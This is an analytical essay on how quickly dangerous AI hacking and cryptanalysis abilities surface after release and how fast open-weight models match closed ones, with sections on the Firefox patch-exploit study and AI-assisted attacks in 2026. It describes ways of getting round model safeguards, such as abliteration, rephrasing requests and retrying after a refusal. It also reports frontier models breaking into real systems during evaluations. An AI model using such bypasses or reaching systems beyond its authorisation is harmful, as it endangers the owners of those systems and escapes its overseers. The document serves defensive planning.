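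Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, about four months after Claude Code's general release. The attackers had started earlier, so they needed four months at most. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, two months after Anthropic did.

### The attack on HAWK

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it reported that the model could find and exploit flaws in almost any software, including the code libraries that programs use for encryption. The flaws in those libraries came from programmers' mistakes in applying the mathematics. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covered hacking challenges and simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic also said that no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough to measure the model. These evaluations all concerned software and networks, so they gave little evidence of whether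 the model could find a weakness in the mathematics of encryption itself.

On 28 July, 16 weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) showed that Claude could find such weaknesses. The main target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer verify, for example, that a website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody was using it yet.

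HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, an attacker who sees a disguised version of a known lattice has to work out how the two match up. Some lattices have hidden symmetries, which are ways of moving the whole grid so that it lands exactly on itself. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit the right kind of symmetry if they could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and used it to speed up the search for the secret key.

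For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to find the key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. Larger keys are still impractical to break. HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and it would then lose much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together in a scaffold that gave them mathematical software and published research. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The Anthropic researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and gave mostly organisational advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Expert help therefore contributed much less to this result than to Heelan's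 work with o3.

Outside testers often get a week, so they would have had time for the 60 hours. To find this ability before release, they would have had to think of testing mathematical cryptography and be willing to spend $100,000 on one problem.

A second result in the same announcement shows how easily a tester could have concluded that the ability didn't exist. Anthropic asked the model to improve on known attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. At first the model made no serious attempt and described even five and six rounds as too hard. A researcher then wrote that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. In response, the model rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas.

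After some progress on six rounds of AES, the researcher moved the target to seven and sent only three more substantive messages over the next three days, mainly telling the model to keep looking for something difficult. The model found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack, but it still requires an impossible amount of data and doesn't threaten the full cipher. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considered the HAWK and AES results very different in quality.

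By the end, the model had written about a billion tokens, 20 times the 50 million that AISI allowed in its experiments with large budgets. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES method was correct. Testers with a week's access could have produced such a result without being able to confirm it. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

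The ability went unnoticed for less than the full 16 weeks. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, between 8 and 12 weeks after the model's launch, and spent part of the remaining time consulting the US government and industry. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI was testing a newer and more capable version of the model by May. Anthropic may also have used a newer version for HAWK, in which case some of the delay was time spent improving the model.

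### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Software companies often publish a security fix some time before users receive it. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read code changes before the next version ships. It labels security fixes as ordinary improvements and, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix. But a skilled reader can work out the original flaw from the changed code and attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call the time between publishing a fix and delivering it the patch gap.

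In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for an attacker with little skill. They gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only information public on the day that version was released. They gave it one opening instruction, to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and then it worked without help (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

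GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Firefox now gets weekly updates, so an attacker working at this speed would have several days to use each exploit.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so the six successful attacks made up only about 6% of the total. Once the setup worked, attacking the next version was cheap. A real attacker wouldn't need to recreate what was public on a past date, but would still have to pay for some failed experiments.

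The six successes are also weaker evidence about future attacks than six independent successes would be. Attacks on the most recent versions had to combine a newly fixed flaw with a separate, unpublished one to get past Firefox's protections. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The next attack of this kind will need another unpublished flaw, and the study doesn't show how often the model could find one.

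Earlier evaluations had come close to predicting the result. Z.ai had advertised the model's skill at writing exploits, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws. That score calls for the same caution as the GPT-4 result, because the model succeeds about five times as often on CyberGym when it gets a description of the flaw, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out. In September, CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and Fasano and colleagues showed that it could build complete exploits.

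*Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 8 June 2026) describes a study in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox security fixes, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them. Claude models already on sale could also build some exploits once Anthropic had switched off their safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could crash Windows using 13 of 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview using 18.

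Epoch added that an attacker could now do this with a model that anyone can download. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after the August announcement, so Mozilla had about 12 weeks between the June study and the day anyone could run GLM-5.3 without supervision. That interval gave useful warning only of attacks using the open-weight model. If attackers could get round the safeguards on the Claude models already on sale, they could have built some of these exploits before the June study appeared.

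### Why the sample misleads

Epoch also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. Teams rarely publish failures like this. Suppose 100 teams each look for an unreported ability in a released model. Five find one and publish it, and one of the other 95 publishes its failure. The true success rate is 5%, but a reader of the published results sees five successes in six attempts. Nobody knows how many teams have looked and found nothing, so readers can't use the table to estimate how likely a new model is to have a dangerous ability that its developer missed.

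Failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed against Chrome. The strongest evidence that an ability is absent comes from developers or researchers who search hard for it and disclose their methods and budgets, as OpenAI did when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible.

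The intervals in the table fall from 20 months for GPT-3 to a few weeks or months for recent models, partly because recent models haven't been in use long enough for longer delays to appear. Mythos Preview, for example, had been in use for only eight months by early December 2026, so nobody could yet have found an ability in it after 13 months, as Fang's group did with GPT-4. More people also examine each model now, which probably shortens the delays, but the table doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

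It is also hard to tell how much of a discovery is due to the model. Mozilla attributes its sharp rise in useful AI bug reports to the models becoming much more capable and its engineers becoming much better at using them, both over a few months. A new method used on an old model can lead to the same discovery as an old method used on a new model, but only the first case would show that testers had missed something. To find out which happened, researchers would have to run the new method on the old model, as Project Zero did with GPT-4 Turbo.

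The intervals in the five cases marked "new" range from 22 days to 20 months. An average would mean little with so few cases and such uncertain dates. If attackers could already use a model and could have found the same method, the interval shows how late the public warning may have come. It can't show when attackers found the method, because those who discover an ability have strong reasons to keep it secret.

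The cases show that a few months without new findings after a release are poor evidence that a model is safe. Three months after release, people had published only one of the five new abilities, GLM-5.2's, which took only a standard test to find. For a better estimate, researchers would need to retest a fixed list of released models every few months with the latest techniques and publish every result, including failures.

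## How soon open-weight models catch up

Even if a developer guards a closed model perfectly, the warning interval ends when anyone can download a model with the same ability. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model first having an ability and an open-weight model matching it. In 2026, most measurements of the lag for hacking were between four and seven months.

### What changes when the weights are public

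Once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban accounts or withdraw it. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals, either through further training or through abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and removes it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested refusals only by prompting, and it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

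Attackers may not have to remove a model's safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of the British institute's tasks but complied when the testers asked again.

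Companies often launch a model on their own service before publishing its weights, leaving a short time to act on a warning. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing centres published a joint assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 for safety evaluations with vetted security partners, then released the weights under a permissive licence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

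### The British tests of July 2026

The AI Security Institute published its first measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were probably the leading open-weight models when they were released, and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

The main test had 70 tasks, each covering a narrow skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight normally required an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That is a small budget by recent standards, but the institute found the same matches when it used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

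GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, including the hardest. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also ran the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a company network with about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when new.

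The institute gives the range less weight because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have failed to keep to a long plan, in which case a better scaffold might help.

Together, the tests put the lag at four to seven months. The institute's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had put it at six to ten months. The institute thinks the newer figures may slightly overstate the lag, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

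The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

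### Other measurements

CAISI combined the results of many tests into one score for hacking and another for overall ability. Epoch AI did something similar with its general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of that index built from hacking benchmarks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises the Lyptus study of time horizons, which included one open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reasoned about photographs of half-built furniture. The newest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

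| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Length of hacking tasks | GLM-5 (February 2026) | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
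| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Best in September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Raschka | General scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro (December 2026) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General scores | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 177 days |

None of these tests measures how long open-weight models take to catch up in helping someone make a biological weapon, and the AI Security Institute warns against applying its hacking figures to other abilities.

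### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model scored higher than a closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

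The 5% rule can count an open-weight model as level with a model that scored somewhat higher. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November 2025. Without the rule, it would count as having caught up with GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

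The gap in points favours the longer figure. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so eight points equals nearly seven months of progress.

The estimated lag also depends on whether it is measured on the day of a release or averaged over time. The lag is smallest on the day an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one follows. The AI Security Institute compared release dates, while Epoch averaged over the whole period, including the weeks between releases when the lag was growing.

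The measured lag differs most between public and private benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones, but they usually can't see the questions of a private one.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points (75% to 81%) on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, and by 36 points (42% to 78%) on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. The tests differ in other ways, and the public one leaves the best models little room to pull ahead, so training on familiar questions may explain only part of the difference. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6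 on the private test, although Z.ai had described the model as better than Opus 4.7 at coding.

Private tests may also overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may be set up badly and make the models perform worse. CAISI ruled out the worst of these setup problems by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

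An attacker's target resembles a private test, since nobody has trained the model on that network. The longer figures may therefore describe real attacks better. But anyone setting a deadline for defences should plan for the shorter ones, because being ready three months late is much worse than being ready three months early.

### Looking back and looking forward

Each of these lags measures how old a closed model was when an open-weight model matched it, but defenders need to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model.

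OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores on 20 January 2025. That made the lag 4.3 months, but nobody could have known this in September. If a closed model first reaches level $x$ on day $c(x)$ and an open-weight model first reaches it on day $o(x)$, the lag at that level is

$$L(x) = o(x) - c(x).$$

The lag can be measured when $x$ is the level of the newest open-weight model, because the dates when closed and open-weight models reached that level are both known. Forecasting the next lag means setting $x$ to the level of the newest closed model and estimating $o(x)$, the future date when an open-weight model reaches it. Past lags are a good guide to the next one only if the lag stays about the same from level to level.

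The AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months may not hold after a large jump in ability. The institute saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had caught up only with models from before those jumps, so the institute warned that its estimate could not predict when open-weight models would make similar jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking.

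Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was at the level that the older trend would have reached seven months later, in November. If open-weight models keep following that trend six and a half months behind it, they would match Mythos Preview in late May 2027, 13.5 months after its announcement. Adding only the lag to the announcement date gives late October 2026, seven months earlier. Which date is the better estimate depends on whether the jump was a one-off that open-weight developers have to work through at the old pace.

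Open-weight models may also improve suddenly. On 23 July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* described an open-weight developer that still seemed well behind the leading closed models. On ExploitBench, a model receives a real flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

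Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's had arrived, though on Barry's index, GLM-5.3 is level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. A defender who planned on the long forecast after seeing the July results might have lost most of the expected time within a month.

How soon open-weight models catch up also depends on how reliable they have to be. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, and the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven. Ten runs are too few to establish its true success rate, but if that rate is 10%, an attacker who can make seven attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.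 Kimi K3 is already useful to such an attacker, while an attacker who gets only one try would need a better model. In October, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the company's best result so far for an open-weight model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

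### Why abilities spread

Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, because chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developers, gets a better model for the same money.

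They illustrate falling costs with a program that recognises objects in pictures, which cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues conclude from the two effects that the biggest spenders will usually be first to reach a new ability, including a dangerous one, followed by smaller companies and then by researchers and individuals. The leaders can stay ahead because each improvement in efficiency helps them too. But their lead does little to extend a warning interval, which depends on how fast the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls. If a certain level of hacking ability is enough to break into a typical hospital, it makes no difference to the hospital that the leading companies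 have since moved on to something better.

For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that people use only models they have trained themselves. This assumption doesn't hold for open-weight models. Once a company with a large budget publishes one, an individual who could never have trained it can download it the same day. However, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on advanced data-centre chips, which an attacker would have to rent or buy. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

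Reductions in the compute needed to reach a given capability can't easily explain the short lag on their own. According to estimates in Epoch's database, OpenAI used $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-5, and Moonshot used $5.8 \times 10^{24}$, about an eleventh as many, to train the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the general index, just under GPT-5's 150.0.

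For image recognition, Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed every nine months. At that rate, closing an elevenfold difference would take

$$9 \times \log_2(11.4) \approx 32 \text{ months}.$$

Methods for language models may have improved faster, and Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. But even if the compute needed halved every four months, better methods alone would take 14 months to close the gap. Moonshot must have had some other advantage, or Kimi K2.5 must be weaker than its benchmark scores suggest.

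Distillation may help open-weight developers catch up, because training on a stronger model's answers lets them imitate good ways of solving problems instead of discovering them. The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. This would make sense if closed models refuse to write complete exploits, since their answers would then include many examples of the early steps and few of the last ones. In that case, safeguards on closed models would also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills to open ones. But GLM-5.3 acquired these skills soon afterwards, so any such delay can be short.

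Open-weight models can also catch up quickly through further training of an existing model. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all of the improvement to further training, mostly practice on tasks in simulated environments. The two models were announced 59 days apart. A developer with a strong base model, or anyone who downloads it and has enough chips, data and skill, can therefore give a model a dangerous ability without the long and expensive work of pretraining a new one.

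### Whether the lag will grow or shrink

According to the AI Security Institute, the lag on hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but the lag on general ability seems to have grown slightly. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. In the first part of 2026, it put the average at four months. On the 17 benchmarks mentioned above, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has widened since on both public and private tests. A recent focus on programming and hacking among open-weight developers could explain both trends, but the measurements are too different to be sure.

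The strongest reason to expect a longer lag is China's limited supply of chips, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by using chips in data centres abroad.

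A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres.

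Longer gaps between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. Moonshot's expected delay would therefore add about three months to the average lag if Moonshot were the only open-weight developer. It would add more if each model also came out further behind the frontier.

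But the rule doesn't restrict all of Moonshot's competitors. In Raschka's comparison, the best open-weight model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights and Amazon stayed the same distance behind the frontier, the lag on general ability would grow by less than three months. The rule also doesn't affect weights that are already public, or further training of the kind that produced GLM-5.3, for which a company may have enough chips at home.

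Faster progress at the frontier has a less certain effect. The AISI was unsure whether the jumps of April 2026 began a faster trend. If leading companies speed up because they have more chips, followers may fall further behind. If they speed up by using methods that others can copy, the lag in months could stay the same or even shrink while the difference in ability at any moment grows.

Closed developers can also lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, and open-weight developers can do so by holding back a model's weights. Z.ai's two-week delay was short, but it showed that an open-weight developer may postpone a release because of a model's hacking ability. A longer delay would help only if rivals waited too, since an attacker needs just one sufficiently capable model.

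On this evidence, the new chip rule is more likely to add a few months to the lag than to stop open-weight models from catching up, and any effect will probably take time to appear. Defenders planning in December 2026 still have good reason to assume that attackers will have an open-weight equivalent of a new closed model within four to seven months. It may take longer after a large jump in capability, but defenders can't rely on the extra time.

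### What defenders gain from open weights

Open weights have large benefits, including for the people who need the warning. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company. It can adapt the model to its own systems and keep using it even if the provider changes or withdraws it. The AI Security Institute adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to weights.

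When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, released only weeks earlier, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated and says that developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all. He argues that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

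Both arguments have some force, because the benefit depends heavily on the defender. Hugging Face is an AI company whose engineers could use a new model during an attack. Most hospitals have no such staff, and would gain more if only the people who maintain their software had the model for a few months. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their advantage for defence, by running many copies of a stronger model to find and stop threats from weaker ones. They caution that some abilities may still favour the attacker. For example, a model might help design a toxic agent, and a more capable model might fail to find a cure.

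## From an available model to an actual attack or weapon

Someone who downloads a capable model usually can't break into a hospital's network with it that day, let alone make a pathogen, because they first need other things that take time to get. People who expect evaluations to warn early enough are counting partly on this delay. In hacking, attackers mostly lacked software, which spreads as easily as a model does. A biological weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill, which nobody can download.

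### What "usable" means for four actors

An ability is usable by an actor from the first day on which that actor could cause the harm with it, at an affordable cost and with a reasonable chance of success. In the earlier formula, the attacker takes the fastest of several routes to a model. But each route also requires ingredients other than the model, such as a scaffold, money or skill, and the attacker has to wait for the slowest of them:

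$$T_i = \min_j \max_k T_{ijk}.$$

Here $T_{ijk}$ is the day on which actor $i$, following route $j$, has ingredient $k$. Suppose an open-weight model comes out in April and a good scaffold in July, and the attacker already has everything else. The ability becomes usable in July, and defenders would have had no extra time if the developer had held the model back until June.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the attacker before a test begins, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. These attributes help explain why some actors can use the same model sooner than others.

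| Actor | The ability is usable when | Often still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | A ready-made tool and plain instructions are enough | Skill to notice and repair failures; for biology, materials and laboratory practice |
| Criminal group | Attacks on many targets earn more than they cost | Steady access to a model; a scaffold that works without much supervision |
| State | The model adds speed or scale to what its own experts can do | Little for hacking; for new kinds of weapon, scientific judgement |
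| Developer's own model, acting without authorisation | It runs with tools and has a path to real systems | Only a gap in the test environment or an exposed password |

Some developers specify the type of attacker in their thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers moderately resourced teams with expert support that want to make something far worse than COVID-19.

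Lack of money is a weaker barrier than it seems, because criminals can steal access to models. Amazon found groups linked to China stealing the keys that customers use to reach AI services (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The groups used the stolen keys to run AI agents that looked for more keys, so the victims paid for the operation.

A developer's own model needs the least additional help to carry out an attack. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In most cases they got in by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. The testers had already given them tools, computing time and a goal that involved hacking. As with the attack on Hugging Face, the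 test itself gave the models the opportunity before anyone could act on a warning.

### How long safeguards hold

Safeguards are the first obstacle for most people who want to misuse a closed model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. This is a large improvement, but it still delayed the experts by only about one working day.

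Attackers took longer in a public test. In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a prototype filter for questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight stages.

Both figures measure effort under test conditions. A real attacker's account may be banned partway through, and the developer can repair a closed model's safeguards once it learns they have failed. A novice may also have to wait until a more skilled person shares or sells a method. But it would be rash to count on a closed model's safeguards to stop a skilled attacker for months after release.

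Safeguards have done even less to prevent hacking with open-weight models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the models attackers used most had no observable guardrails for hacking, so safeguards added no delay for those models.

Account bans are also much less effective when attackers buy access from illegal resellers or use stolen keys. The attacker's activity then appears under a customer's account, and if the developer closes that account, the attacker moves to another.

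### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software companies then issued security fixes at record rates. But according to Martin, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by 22 September.

On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), presented its annual report and warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. But Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were finding.

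Ten days later, the FBI issued its alert about Artex, a free framework for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents turn it into commands and run them. The user supplies the model that Artex runs on. Artex works with Claude and GPT models, but analysts who examined attackers' systems most often found Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models.

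The FBI says the developer published Artex in July, while Greig dates the release to August. The developer said it was meant for authorised testing, but attackers were using it by August. On 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer took the original down, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. That count may include panels run by legitimate testers, and it excludes panels on private networks.

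Some attackers using Artex gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, attacks on financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI concluded that the framework let people with minimal technical expertise attack several organisations at once. In at least one intrusion, however, ordinary security software blocked the agents' attempts to move on to the network's central servers.

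On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), it attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to ready-made frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, but the frameworks searched more thoroughly and worked faster than people do, and they cost little to run. Their conspicuous activity makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC expects that future versions may be stealthier.

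The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also concluded on 1 December that AI had changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), it described "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

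Attackers may have found something new in one case. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers using Cairn, another framework, appeared to have discovered a previously unknown software flaw while breaking into universities in Asia, though *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) describes this as an allegation. One possible case doesn't change the overall pattern of attackers finding nothing new, but the hardest evaluations test for the ability to find such flaws.

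Nobody has published a reliable count of AI-assisted attacks. The best available figure comes from companies that help victims after a breach, which told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. That increase includes attacks that didn't involve AI, so it can't show how many breaches AI caused. The head of one of these companies, Israel's Sygnia, realised on 29 October that it had reached its limit, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). But Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) found that not all security companies agreed that they were struggling.

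### The delay between ability and harm

DeepSeek's Flash models are its cheaper line, so they were probably no better at hacking than V4-Pro. British testers had found V4-Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. On this estimate, closed models had the necessary ability eight or nine months before the first known misuse of Artex, and about nine months before the rise that the NCSC dates to September.

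The delay was much shorter for a well-organised group. The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code in 2025 began within four months of the product's release, a full year before the marked rise in attacks. Most organisations therefore had much of a year to prepare for mass attacks, but far less time to prepare for attacks by well-organised groups.

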